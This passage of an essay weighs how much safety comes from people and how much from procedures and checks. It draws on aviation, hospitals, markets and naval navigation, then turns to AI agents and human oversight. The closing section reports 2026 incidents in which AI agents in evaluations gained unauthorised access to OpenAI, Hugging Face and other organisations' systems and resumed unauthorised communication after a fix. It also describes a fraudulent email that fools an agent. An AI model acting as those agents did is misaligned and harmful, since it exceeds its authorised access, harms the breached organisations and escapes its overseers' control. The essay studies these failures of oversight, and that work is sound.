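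According to Hollnagel and colleagues, success and failure both come from such adjustments. Suppose a doctor orders blood tests before examining her patients. This usually saves an hour, but one day she orders the wrong test because she hasn't heard a patient's whole story. A rule against ordering tests early would prevent that error but make everyone else wait longer.

How much an organisation relies on people to improvise adjustments depends partly on whether it can wait for better conditions. Hollnagel and colleagues think aviation needs few such adjustments, because engineers have designed it well and airlines can cancel flights in bad weather. Hospitals, by contrast, often cannot postpone treatment. EUROCONTROL, however, maintains that performance in air traffic management must also vary, so the two founding papers seem to disagree about aviation.

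### A missed drug before surgery

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and one of the main critics of Safety-II, describes a real case in *Safety-III* in which a nurse did not give a patient a required drug before an operation, and the patient suffered as a result. The hospital was new to this type of surgery. Patients in similar operations had not needed the drug, and nobody told the nurse that this patient did. She and the doctor did not discuss it at their usual handover. The electronic record did not specify who should give the drug, and everyone thought someone else was doing it. Staff could not easily tell from the record that nobody had given it.

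A Safety-I investigator, as Hollnagel and colleagues describe the view, looks for what failed and finds that the nurse omitted a drug. The hospital might then retrain her or add a box for her to tick. A Safety-II investigator first asks how patients usually get the right drugs before surgery. He finds that the nurse did what she had always done, and that the short handover normally works because everyone already knows who does what. Staff didn't know this for the new operation, so the hospital should have them agree on their tasks whenever it introduces a new procedure.

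A good investigator might reach the second conclusion without having heard of Safety-II. Reason's system approach also leads from the nurse to her working conditions, and Leveson's method found the same gaps, though only after the third such omission. But *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* explains that a model's assumptions shape what an analysis finds. The "domino" model from the 1930s, for instance, mostly directs attention to the person, so an investigator who used it might stop at the nurse.

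Leveson rejects the claim that success and failure happen in the same way. She argues that a driver who brakes in time and one who doesn't have done different things, and that an investigator already knows why drivers usually brake. But the nurse in her own example left out a drug in every operation, and this harmed a patient only when the operation changed. The claim therefore seems true of some accidents and false of others. Even in the nurse's case, studying only the successful operations would not have revealed the danger, because leaving out the drug had been harmless in them. Someone also had to know that the new operation required the drug.

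### When a procedure gets the credit

Verhagen and colleagues mention an experienced secretary who used a personal checklist to follow patients' blood-thinning treatment around the time of surgery, although this was not formally part of the job. When a treatment plan departed from standard practice, the secretary could phone the doctors and ask whether that was intentional.

Managers who see few errors in such a department may credit its official procedure. Suppose managers do this at the bank where Ben makes a mistake in one payment out of a hundred. The bank requires a second signature, and the colleague who signs also compares each payment with last month's, though nobody asked her to. Together, the signature and her habit catch nine errors in ten, leaving mistakes in 0.1 percent of payments. If the signature alone would catch only half, a new branch that copies only the signature rule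 will have mistakes in 0.5 percent of payments, five times as many.

This changes the claim about human safety but doesn't refute it. As the doctors' colleague, the secretary is part of their surroundings, whether or not a procedure mentions the checklist. A doctor who moved to a hospital without such a secretary would lose a check. Safety-II adds that nobody could find this check by reading the rulebook.

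Adjustments can also make work less safe, as the workaround behind Citigroup's $81 trillion error did. A procedure that looks useless, such as the double-check in Sydney, might work well if people followed it. So Safety-II gives a reason to doubt that procedures are as responsible for safe outcomes as they seem, but not to assume that people's adjustments are responsible instead.

### What pilots do on normal flights

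Aviation researchers have tried to compare the harm people cause with the harm they prevent. Holbrook and Null cite studies that implicate human error in up to 80 percent of aviation accidents. Such figures can make automation look obviously safer. In a talk to pilots, Holbrook quoted a 2016 Uber document that linked the safest operation of its planned air taxis to "full autonomy as quickly as possible". He objected that this assumes people make flying less safe.

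The 80 percent figure can't show that, because it leaves out the accidents that people prevented. Suppose equipment faults would cause 100 crashes over some period if nobody dealt with them. Pilots prevent 98 of these crashes but cause eight others. Eight of the ten actual crashes, or 80 percent, then involve pilot error. Replacing the pilots with a computer that never made their mistakes but couldn't handle the faults would result in 100 crashes instead of ten.

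Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) make a similar objection in their NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*. The industry collects a lot of data on failures but lacks data on what people do to make ordinary flights succeed, so it bases its safety decisions on a small, unrepresentative sample.

Holbrook illustrates the imbalance with a thought experiment, which the pilots' union ALPA presents to its members in *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024). In observations of normal flights described in a 2013 report, pilots intervened to manage an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of flights. From 2007 to 2016, jets worldwide made about 629,000 successful flights for every accident. At that rate of intervention, pilots managed a malfunction on about 126,000 flights per accident. If human error contributes to 80 percent of accidents, they managed a malfunction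 on about 157,000 flights for each accident involving human error (0.2 × 629,000 / 0.8).

ALPA concludes that pilots kept flights safe more than 157,000 times for each of these accidents. But this counts every malfunction as a threat to the flight, and many are probably minor. If one malfunction in 1,000 would have caused an accident without the pilots, they prevented about 157 accidents for each one they contributed to. If only one in a million would have, they contributed to about six accidents for each one they prevented. Pilots prevented more accidents than they contributed to if more than one malfunction in 157,000 would otherwise have caused an accident. That seems very likely, since some malfunctions are engine failures or fires, but the thought experiment doesn't establish it.

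*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* notes that "little or no quantitative data exists" on how many accidents crews avert. It describes an experiment in which NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration used a Boeing 737-800 simulator to evaluate what pilots contribute after a hydraulic failure. Such experiments can show what would have happened without the pilot's action, which observations of normal flights cannot.

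Airline pilots work in pairs, with checklists, warning lights and years of training for malfunctions, so even a reliable count of prevented accidents would not show how much the pilots contributed apart from these supports. The observations are therefore better evidence for keeping people in the cockpit than for the claim that people don't depend on their colleagues and procedures.

### Does Safety-II prevent accidents?

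Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, argues that nobody has shown that Safety-II improves safety. He cites a review of 472 works on resilience engineering, the field from which Safety-II developed, and says it reported none that demonstrated an effect on safety performance. Another review, of 46 works on safety management, found that quantitative studies of whether the approach is useful were "entirely missing". These reviews, published in 2017 and 2018, show that researchers had done little testing by then, not that Safety-II had failed the tests.

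Cooper also points to the Australian construction industry, which has used "positive performance indicators" since 1994. These measure what a company does to manage safety instead of how many people get hurt. Researchers rarely found a reliable link between the indicators and safety outcomes. This is a reason for caution about replacing accident counts, though the indicators don't measure the everyday improvisation that interests Hollnagel.

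In his most vivid example, from deep-sea fishing, he writes that captains who make every decision alone keep fishing in more and more dangerous conditions, and that fatal accident rates halve when formal safety structures are in place. This is evidence that surroundings matter, unless the boats with formal structures also differed in other ways. It is weaker evidence against Safety-II, because Hollnagel and colleagues say that organisations can keep many of their existing safety practices, and they don't recommend a captain whom nobody can overrule.

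Cooper also complains that the new approach has no safety methods of its own. Its followers use briefings before a job, observations by colleagues and pauses to reassess the risks, all of which were already common. Analysts have compared planned with actual work since the 1960s. If he is right, a hospital could use the helpful parts of Safety-II without adopting its definition of safety. Cooper favours a rival approach, behaviour-based safety, but his complaint about missing evidence doesn't depend on that preference.

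Verhagen and colleagues are more sympathetic to Safety-II, but they also find few studies that have developed and tested an intervention based on it. Researchers often use Hollnagel's *functional resonance analysis method*, which maps how variation in one part of the work affects the others. It can show, for example, that a busy ward delays a discharge, which keeps an emergency patient waiting. But it gives little guidance on what to change. Someone who wants to reduce a harmful variation may end up writing a stricter rule, which is the kind of solution Safety-II was supposed to improve on.

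They also think it is paradoxical to judge Safety-II by counting harmful events, and suggest assessing how well an organisation learns and responds instead. Replacing the count seems mistaken, because a hospital could get better at discussing its work without harming fewer patients. If Safety-II makes more treatments go right, and the hospital treats as many patients as before, fewer treatments should go wrong.

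A success can be equally hard to interpret. In the Michigan Keystone project, hospitals reduced bloodstream infections from catheters after they introduced a checklist and a cart with the necessary supplies, and gave nurses more authority. On the Safety-I view, the checklist stopped people from leaving out steps. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that local teams also contributed by adapting the checklist and redesigning their daily work. Both explanations fit the result. A trial could help decide between them by comparing infection rates in hospitals that had to use a fixed checklist with rates in hospitals that could adapt it.

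Verhagen and colleagues propose matching the safety approach to the type of work. Checklists and strict routines suit operations that a specialised clinic performs in nearly the same way every day. Patients with several interacting diseases need staff who have more freedom to adjust, and an extra barrier in these patients' care may add complexity without improving safety.

### Leveson's Safety-III

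Leveson thinks Hollnagel compares his proposal with a kind of safety management that hardly anyone practises. Hospitals sterilise their instruments before anyone gets an infection, and engineers have tried to prevent accidents for at least a century. Engineers also keep people in automated systems because people can handle unexpected events, so they don't regard people mainly as a hazard.

This is a fair objection to calling Safety-I "reactive". However, Hollnagel's definition of Safety-I also covers responses to unacceptable risks, which an organisation can identify before an accident. His description is exaggerated, but Leveson herself writes that standard safety engineering explains accidents as linear chains of failures, one of the main features he attributes to Safety-I.

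Leveson also objects that "things that go right" is too vague to define safety. A chemical plant that meets its production target more often has more things going right, even if it also releases more poison. The two definitions set the same target only if the number of events stays fixed and "right" means "without harm". She instead defines safety as freedom from losses that the people concerned find unacceptable.

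Learning from success can also be dangerous, because it breeds overconfidence. Hospitals had used the Therac-25, a radiation machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw contributed to a patient's massive overdose. The earlier uses did not show that the design was safe, because the conditions for an overdose had not yet occurred.

Leveson's alternative, *Safety-III*, is to design the whole system, including its equipment, procedures, management and regulation, so that it stays safe when people and machines behave in unexpected ways. The best solution is to remove the hazard. For example, a hospital can use feeding and oxygen tubes whose connectors don't fit each other, so that a tired nurse cannot mix them up. If the hospital can't remove a hazard, it should make the error less likely and give staff a way to notice and reverse it.

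People can recover from a problem by adapting only if they learn about it in time and have some means to intervene, which limits how much of a safe outcome can be credited to their adapting. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the operators were highly trained, but the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement. They lost the instruments that showed the state of the reactors, along with equipment they needed to respond. Wiener's argument about control includes the same conditions, although he was worried about machines that outpace people.

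Leveson credits system safety engineering with aviation's very low accident rate and calls early attempts to apply Safety-III in healthcare "very promising". But several of the attempts she cites are student theses or workshop presentations, and identifying hazards doesn't by itself show that fewer patients come to harm. Cooper's demand for field studies applies to Safety-III too.

### What is a fact and what is a definition

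Leveson and Hollnagel agree that people must adapt because no designer can foresee everything. They also agree that conditions affect how well people adapt, though Leveson puts much more weight on design. The Fukushima operators could do little without instruments, which would have been useless without people who understood them. In such cases neither the people nor the system would be enough alone, so it makes little sense to ask which produced the safety.

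Some of the remaining disagreement is about which words to use, and settling it would not change how many patients receive the wrong treatment. The secretary's checklist is a personal habit until the hospital writes it into the job description, when it becomes a procedure, even if the secretary uses it in the same way. Whether "safety" should mean the absence of harm or the success of the work as a whole is also a choice of words.

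How many errors the secretary's checklist catches is an empirical question, and so is whether it would catch as many if it were compulsory. The Sydney results suggest that it might not, since only the double-checks that nurses chose to do were associated with fewer errors. If a hospital required the checklist, staff might fill in the form but stop phoning the doctors.

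## Dividing the credit between a person and the surroundings

A hospital could not say what share of its safety record it owes to the secretary's checklist, even if it knew exactly how many errors the checklist catches. The doctors' care also prevents harm, and the more careful they are, the fewer errors they leave for the secretary to find.

### Why the order matters

Suppose a careless clerk working alone does harm in 10 percent of cases and a careful clerk working alone does harm in 1 percent. Suppose also that a colleague's check stops 90 percent of either clerk's errors.

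| | Harm without the check | Harm with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Careless clerk | 10% | 1% |
| Careful clerk | 1% | 0.1% |

If a clerk is careless and nobody checks the work, hiring a careful clerk instead prevents 9 percentage points of harm, and so does adding a check alone. Doing both prevents 9.9 points, not 18, so whichever change comes second seems to contribute only 0.9 points. One manager could therefore claim that 91 percent of the office's safety comes from its people, and another could claim the same for its procedures, using the same four numbers.

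Game theorists often divide such a total with the *Shapley value*, which gives each contributor the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the contributors could arrive. Here care and the check each get (9 + 0.9)/2 = 4.95 points. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, contributors who always add the same amount as each other get equal shares, a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares for two separate tasks add up to the shares for both together.

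The conditions sound fair, but the result still depends on three choices that can't be made from the office's records. One is the baseline. If the realistic alternative to the careful clerk does harm in 2 percent of cases instead of 10, care gets only 0.55 of the 1.9 points prevented, and the check gets 1.35. Another is how many contributors to count. The check might really be a colleague who catches 80 percent of errors and a delay that catches half of the rest. Counting them separately lowers care's share of the 9.9 points from 4.95 to 4.35, though nothing in the office has changed. The third is whether to measure the reduction in harm in percentage points or as a ratio. Care and the check each divide the harm by ten, whichever comes first, so someone who uses ratios doesn't need to average over the two orders.

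The 4.95 figure also doesn't predict the effect of any decision. If an employer keeps the careful clerk but drops the check, harm rises by 0.9 points, from 0.1 to 1 percent, which is ten times as much harm. The claim that human safety belongs "partly" to the surroundings is therefore most useful as a prediction that the same people would do more harm without them. That prediction can be true even if there is no correct way to divide the credit.

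### Traders who bid at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) tested how much surroundings can achieve when participants have almost no skill. They replaced the people in an experimental market with programs that named prices at random.

Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that the experiment grew out of a course on computer trading at Carnegie Mellon University. His students traded an imaginary good in a *double auction*, where buyers announce bids, sellers announce asks, and a trade happens when a bid and an ask meet. Six buyers and six sellers took part. Each seller knew only her own costs, such as $34 for her first unit and $46 for her second. Economic theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and the students' prices soon settled in the low eighties.

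Gode and Sunder then had twelve copies of a one-line program trade under the same conditions. A seller's program set a random asking price between the seller's cost and $200, and a buyer's program bid a random amount between zero and the unit's value to the buyer. The programs had no memory and did not learn. Their prices varied more than the students' did, but they captured about 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same as the students. Gode and Sunder were so sceptical of the result that they spent months looking for a mistake in their software.

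This happens because the auction gives priority to the best price, which makes large losses less likely than small ones. If one buyer values a unit at $150 and another at $60, and both bid at random up to their limits, the second buyer will outbid the first only one time in five. If the second buyer's limit is $140, she will win 47 percent of the time, but the unit then goes to someone who values it only $10 less.

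Sunder also estimates how much particular rules contribute when traders bid at random. Without a price system, the market can waste nearly all the possible gains. If traders must honour their bids and the best price has priority, they can expect at least 75 percent of the gains. Letting sellers as well as buyers name prices raises this minimum to 81 percent. But if trading stops after a single round, the minimum is only 50 percent, because many pairs who could have traded fail to agree on a price and have no chance to try again.

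The programs' one sensible feature was that they never traded at a loss. Gode and Sunder treat this as a budget constraint, which makes it sound like a market rule. But in an ordinary market, nobody else knows what a coat is worth to a particular buyer, so no rule can stop her from paying too much. Sunder later wrote that the traders must "have the judgment to avoid losses". When he and Gode let the programs trade at a loss, prices looked much less like those of human traders. Before dividing the credit, we have to decide whether this judgement belongs to the trader or to the market.

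*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that random traders' average prices can be far from the theoretical price when supply and demand are asymmetric. For example, if every seller has a cost of $50 and there are more units for sale than buyers want, competition should push the price down to $50. Random sellers never ask for less than $50 and usually ask for much more, so the average price will be too high. Yet every buyer who values a unit at more than $50 could eventually get one, which would make the market fully efficient. The reply therefore limits Gode and Sunder's claim about prices but leaves their result on efficiency largely intact.

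Skill can still matter a great deal to the individual trader. *ZIP60* reports that Cliff's slightly more capable program, which adapts its prices, outperformed people in experiments where both traded in the same market. Efficiency measures only the traders' total gain, so a market can be 99 percent efficient while one trader does badly. Efficiency is therefore an imperfect model for safety, because a patient who gets the wrong drug is no better off if the next patient's treatment goes well.

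### Clark on institutions

The philosopher Andy Clark used the experiment to argue that institutions supply part of human rationality. *Economic Reason* (Clark, 1997) describes reasoning as a series of quick responses, made under time pressure and closely fitted to structures outside the head. In a competitive market, rules and incentives constrain people so strongly that their thinking may have little effect on the outcome. A firm that ignores its costs will go bankrupt, whatever its managers believe about economics. Voters face no such constraint, so more depends on how they think.

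If Clark is right, we can't infer from someone's sensible behaviour in a well-designed institution that she would behave as sensibly outside it. Gode and Sunder's experiment supports only part of this claim. In terms of the clerks, it compares careless and careful people who all have the check, but it doesn't include careful people without the check, who might also have done well. For example, intelligent traders with no auction rules might invent some.

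### Bringing a ship into harbour

In the 1980s the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation teams on US Navy ships, where the checks consist largely of other people's skill. As a ship nears port, sailors use telescopic sights to read the direction to landmarks and report each direction as a three-digit number. A plotter draws the corresponding lines on a chart. Two lines are enough to locate the ship, but the team always uses three. Three accurate lines form a small triangle, and a misreading makes the triangle larger. For a landmark two nautical miles away, an error of three degrees moves the line by about 190 metres.

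In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins (1989) report that the teams made surprisingly many errors but detected and corrected "virtually all of them". The paper gives no count, so we can't compare the teams with the hospital pharmacist who checked the technicians' work.

They do explain why the teams were good at catching errors. For the sailor at the sight, a direction may be just three digits, but the plotter has to think about where it points, so he notices different mistakes. Sailors start at the sights and move up to plotting later, so the plotter has done the earlier job himself and knows how it goes wrong. Some ships also assign a qualified navigator to watch for errors without doing any of the calculations. This leaves the team with one fewer worker, and Seifert and Hutchins note that such a person often finds an error later than someone involved in the work could have.

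The corrections also taught the person who had made the mistake. In one case, someone asked a novice at noon how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbour at four. He marked a point four hours' sailing from the harbour, and a more experienced sailor pointed out the mistake. If the ship was already an hour from the harbour, the novice's plan would have brought it back three hours late. It could have gone west for only another hour and a half, leaving two and a half hours to return.

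A sailor who has learned from this mistake will be more careful the next time he works alone. Some of that care comes from an earlier check. The table of clerks can't show this because it treats care and checks as separate.

Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, goes further and treats the whole team as the thing that thinks. But he writes that a team does not always think better than one person, and his computer simulations suggested that more communication can make a group's judgement worse. That seems consistent with the problem of primed double-checks.

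### People make the checks

One objection is that the credit belongs to people because they invent these checks, carry them out and repair them. Hutchins would agree with much of this. He writes that humans "create their cognitive powers by creating the environments" in which they use them. Safety-II's advocates would add that staff keep weak procedures working by adapting them.

People in general do deserve this credit, but the plotter who catches a wrong direction is a different person from the sailor who misread it. If the Navy transfers the sailor to a job without a plotter, he loses the plotter's help in finding his mistakes.

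The objection affects the arithmetic more. Careless people also check carelessly, but the example assumed that the check stops 90 percent of errors even in an office full of them. If their checks stop only half of all errors, harm in that office falls from 10 percent to 5. Care, which now includes the checker's care, then gets credit for 6.95 of the 9.9 points, and having the check gets 2.95.

There is some evidence that good checking takes expertise. *Recovery at the edge of error* compares senior doctors with doctors in training in critical care. Both groups made errors and recovered from them, but the senior doctors were better at detecting errors when doing so meant combining several pieces of information. People also use their skill to catch many of their own mistakes, including some that their surroundings helped cause. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes research on pilots who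 misread instruments or operated the wrong control, often because of the cockpit's design, but noticed before anything bad happened.

### People know when someone will check

If people take less care when they expect a check, counting the errors that colleagues catch overestimates how much harm the check prevents. Suppose a clerk makes errors in 5 percent of cases because she relies on her colleague, who catches nine out of ten. The remaining errors do harm in 0.5 percent of cases. If she worked alone, she would take more care and make errors in only 1 percent of cases. The check seems to prevent harm in 4.5 percent of cases, but dropping it would only raise the rate of harm from 0.5 to 1 percent.

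A check can also make people more careful, either because they learn from corrections, as the novice navigator did, or because they don't want a colleague to see their mistakes. In that case, the number of intercepted errors understates the check's contribution. So even with a complete record of intercepted errors, we can't tell what would happen without the check, and an estimate of its contribution based on that record could be too high or too low.

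### People also behave sensibly alone

Many people make good decisions with nobody around to correct them. A ship's navigator, for example, works alone most of the time. A team assembles only when the ship enters or leaves port or has little room to manoeuvre, because the work may then be too much for one person.

A navigator working alone in open water has plenty of time to catch mistakes. A ship 60 nautical miles from the nearest rock and sailing at 15 knots would take four hours to reach it, so the navigator can fix the ship's position several more times and notice an earlier mistake. The Navy adds people at the chart when there is less time to correct mistakes, which suggests that it sees them as a partial substitute for time.

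Driving is a harder case for the claim that surroundings explain most of the safety of human decisions. A driver alone on a country road at night may have only a second or two to correct a mistake, yet nearly all such drives end safely. Road markings and brakes help, but no colleague reviews the driver's steering, and a careless driver in the same car on the same road would be much more likely to crash. Surroundings therefore can't explain most of the safety in every activity, and their share has to be measured case by case.

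### How to separate skill from surroundings

The most informative evidence would come from the same people doing the same work with and without a check. Comparing existing groups is much less reliable because their work may differ. In Michigan, for instance, investigators and the MiDAS computer may have handled different kinds of cases. At sea, navigators tend to work alone in open water and in teams in harbours, so comparing the two groups would mostly show the effect of location. In a simulator, the same sailors could approach the same harbour alone and as a team.

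Researchers also can't rely on people to report their errors. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected fewer drug errors in hospital units with better leadership, but across eight units, detected error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. Her explanation is that the detected rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. A unit that makes 20 errors and reports 15 would look worse than one that makes 30 and reports 6. Independent observers, like those who watched the pharmacy technicians, avoid much of this problem.

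An experiment would also have to separate the effect of a check from the effect of expecting one. A pharmacy could tell its technicians that nobody will verify doses with a blue label, put the labels on at random, and have a pharmacist verify every dose anyway. Observers could then count the errors technicians make when they expect no check, and patients would be as well protected as before unless the technicians worked less carefully.

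In the real pharmacy, the check reduced errors from 3.6 to about 0.75 percent of doses, so it seemed to lower the error rate by 2.85 percentage points. Removing the pharmacist would add 1.25 points to the error rate if technicians made errors in 2 percent of the blue-labelled doses, and 4.25 points if they made errors in 5 percent. The experiment would work only until the technicians discovered the trick, and the observers' presence might make them more careful with every dose.

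## Which checks and delays AI agents leave behind

A company that gives a clerk's job to an AI agent may also remove the colleagues and delays that helped catch the clerk's errors. An ordinary office task shows where someone could catch an error, and which of those points an agent might skip.

### A change of bank details

Priya, a hypothetical accounts clerk, gets an email on Thursday afternoon asking her to send the paper supplier's payments to a new bank account. Suppliers do change banks, but a thief sent this email. The company's rules require Priya to phone the supplier on the number already on file and then fill in a form. Her colleague Daniel has to check the form before he changes the supplier's record, and he has gone home, so it waits until Friday morning. No money leaves until the finance manager signs the weekly list of payments on Tuesday.

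If the company gives Priya's work to an agent, the agent might only read the email and fill in the form, leaving the rest to Daniel and the manager. Or it might also change the record and pay the outstanding invoice, all within a minute of the email's arrival.

| What could stop the error | Priya | Agent that fills in the form | Agent that does the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk finds the email odd | Possible | Possible | Possible |
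| A phone call to the supplier | Required | Only if the company arranges it | Only if the company arranges it |
| A remark from someone at the next desk | Possible | No | No |
| Daniel's check of the form | Yes | Yes | No |
| The wait until Friday morning | Yes | Yes | No |
| The manager's signature on Tuesday | Yes | Yes | No |
| The bank's own checks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose Priya recognises 60 of every 100 fraudulent requests, Daniel catches half of those she misses, and the manager catches a quarter of the rest. Fifteen get past all three. An agent that is as good as Priya but works without Daniel and the manager would let 40 through. It would have to recognise 85 to match all three people together.

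Daniel's check may become less effective even if he stays in the process. With Priya, he could ask whether she had phoned the supplier and what they told her. An agent's form may look complete even though nobody made the call. If the agent also works through a backlog overnight, Daniel will find a pile of forms every morning and have less time for each.

The agent's speed does less harm here than Robodebt's did, because other people decide how many requests arrive. But an email that fools the agent once may well fool it again, whereas Priya would probably be more careful after the first theft. The same email may also fool other companies' agents if they run on the same model.

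Agents also don't have to stop work at night. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a customer whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests to read in the morning. A person still reviewed the work afterwards, as in the table's middle column.

An employee's departure can also expose an error, because the replacement may ask why the company does things this way. *Who Can Say No?* points out that an agent stores an instruction but not its purpose, and keeps running after the person who gave it has moved on. It cites a 2026 survey in which 82 percent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents running, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so these figures are rough.

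### What people do when an agent asks permission

Until recently, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users approved 93 percent of these requests, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that they approved 97 percent.

This doesn't prove that users had stopped reading, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, so a user can compare it with what she wanted, while a single command may mean little to her. The journalist Timothy Lee, in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, recalls that he often didn't understand what Claude Code wanted to do or why. He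 soon got annoyed and gave it blanket permission to run many common commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 percent) rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

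A *classifier*, an AI model that decides whether to block each action, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People had rejected only six of the commands it let through, so adding the human check would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943.

These testers were not protecting their own files, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and the result omits how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. But even developers who caught three times as many dangerous commands would miss most of them.

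Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have used the classifier by default instead of asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### From approving to interrupting

Users can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

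Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work. This is plausible because they most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. But an interruption prevents harm only if the user is watching and the action hasn't finished. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. By early January, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, and probably few users watched those throughout.

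The same study sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Anthropic's models. About 73 percent of the actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People took part in 87 percent of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67 percent in complex ones, where a second opinion might be more useful.

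An AI model made these classifications without data on any later review in customers' own systems, so the true rate of human involvement may be higher than 73 percent. But the study also counts a person who clicks "approve" without reading as involved.

### When the reviewer trusts the machine

People who do read an agent's work may still accept its mistakes. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on automation bias in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they thought well of AI.

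Daniel's job has the same imbalance. He can approve a form with one click, but to reject it he has to phone the supplier and write a note. This was also true when Priya filled in the forms, so the agent makes his check worse only if he trusts it more than he trusted her.

A reviewer may also lose the skill that makes the review useful. In a clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower three months after they began using AI support. Bengio and colleagues consider this research to be at an early stage. If the effect is general, experienced staff who are kept on to check a company's agents could, over some years, become worse at the work they are checking.

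### How long it took to notice in 2026

A person can read every record of an agent's work and still be too late to intervene. *Who Can Say No?* therefore counts having enough time to intervene as a condition of human control.

It applies this test to an incident at OpenAI. In May 2026, engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from agents in the company's internal training and evaluations, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Between May and July, agents compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI's first remedy, unauthorised communication among the agents resumed within days of restarting the evaluations.

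Anthropic then scanned about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the first three on 30 July and that they dated back to April.

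In terms of the toy model of delay, detection seems to have taken most of the time. OpenAI's engineers had a warning about two months before they understood it, much as Knight Capital's staff had 97 emails before the market opened. Both AI companies employ people who understand agents unusually well, so other organisations might take longer. But these two cases may also overstate the usual delay, because incidents that someone notices and stops at once attract less attention.

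### Effort that holds systems together

Delay and effort also limit how much work reaches the checkers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Levels of Friction* that some of this effort is "load bearing", meaning that a system works only because using it is a nuisance. For example, a shop can assume that most refund requests are honest because few people would bother to ask without a reason. If an agent can make these requests with no effort from its user, the shop needs another way to tell which are honest.

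Mowshowitz expects the same problem with lawsuits, which people often don't file because of the expense. He says it has already happened to job applications in the software industry. AI has made them so easy to write that no one who applies through a public website will succeed.

In *Civilizational Metamaterials*, Orban (2026) imagines an environmental agency that receives 200 permit applications a year and spends about 40 hours on each. Consultants using AI then submit 2,000, and reviewing them all fully would take 80,000 hours instead of 8,000. Orban predicts that the analysts will put off decisions, because they can't tell good applications from bad ones without reading them. But they might instead check applications less carefully, since reviewers at the software company whose output doubled approved more changes without a comment. Either way, the agency's check could get slower or weaker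 while its written procedure stayed the same.

Mowshowitz argues from examples and doesn't measure how much harm such obstacles prevent. The study of handgun waiting periods gives his argument some support, because a wait of a few days seems to have reduced homicides even though buyers could still get a gun. But he thinks less friction is better by default, and would gladly let AI handle pointless paperwork. A sick person who gives up on an insurer's forms loses money she is owed, and an agent could get it for her. He advises working out which obstacles matter before they disappear and, where possible, replacing wasted time with a payment, since the money at least goes to someone.

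### Why organisations might keep their checks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that organisations will hand over dangerous decisions quickly. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI a "normal technology" and say its effects will take decades, as electricity's did. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, in fields such as criminal justice and insurance. Most of these used simple statistical methods that were decades old.

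"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety is a major reason AI is adopted slowly. Complex models are hard to test. A tool meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly relied on what doctors already knew. Regulation and the harm mistakes can cause slow adoption further. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because crashes made it too dangerous for them to learn by trial and error.

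Narayanan and Kapoor also expect careless companies to lose business. They compare two self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo and the less cautious Cruise, which fell behind after it lost its licence. They agree that a person who must approve all of an AI agent's actions tends to approve them without real scrutiny, or else the company loses to a less careful competitor. But they regard approving every action as an extreme form of oversight, and expect organisations to rely on other forms, such as audits and limits on what an agent can access. Their essay leaves out military AI, where they think the pressures may differ.

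Lee notes that organisations have always employed people they can't fully trust. An employee gets a key to her own office but not to everyone else's. Such limits can be awkward for a person who does many different tasks. They suit agents better, because a company can run a separate copy for each task, give it only the files it needs and delete it afterwards.

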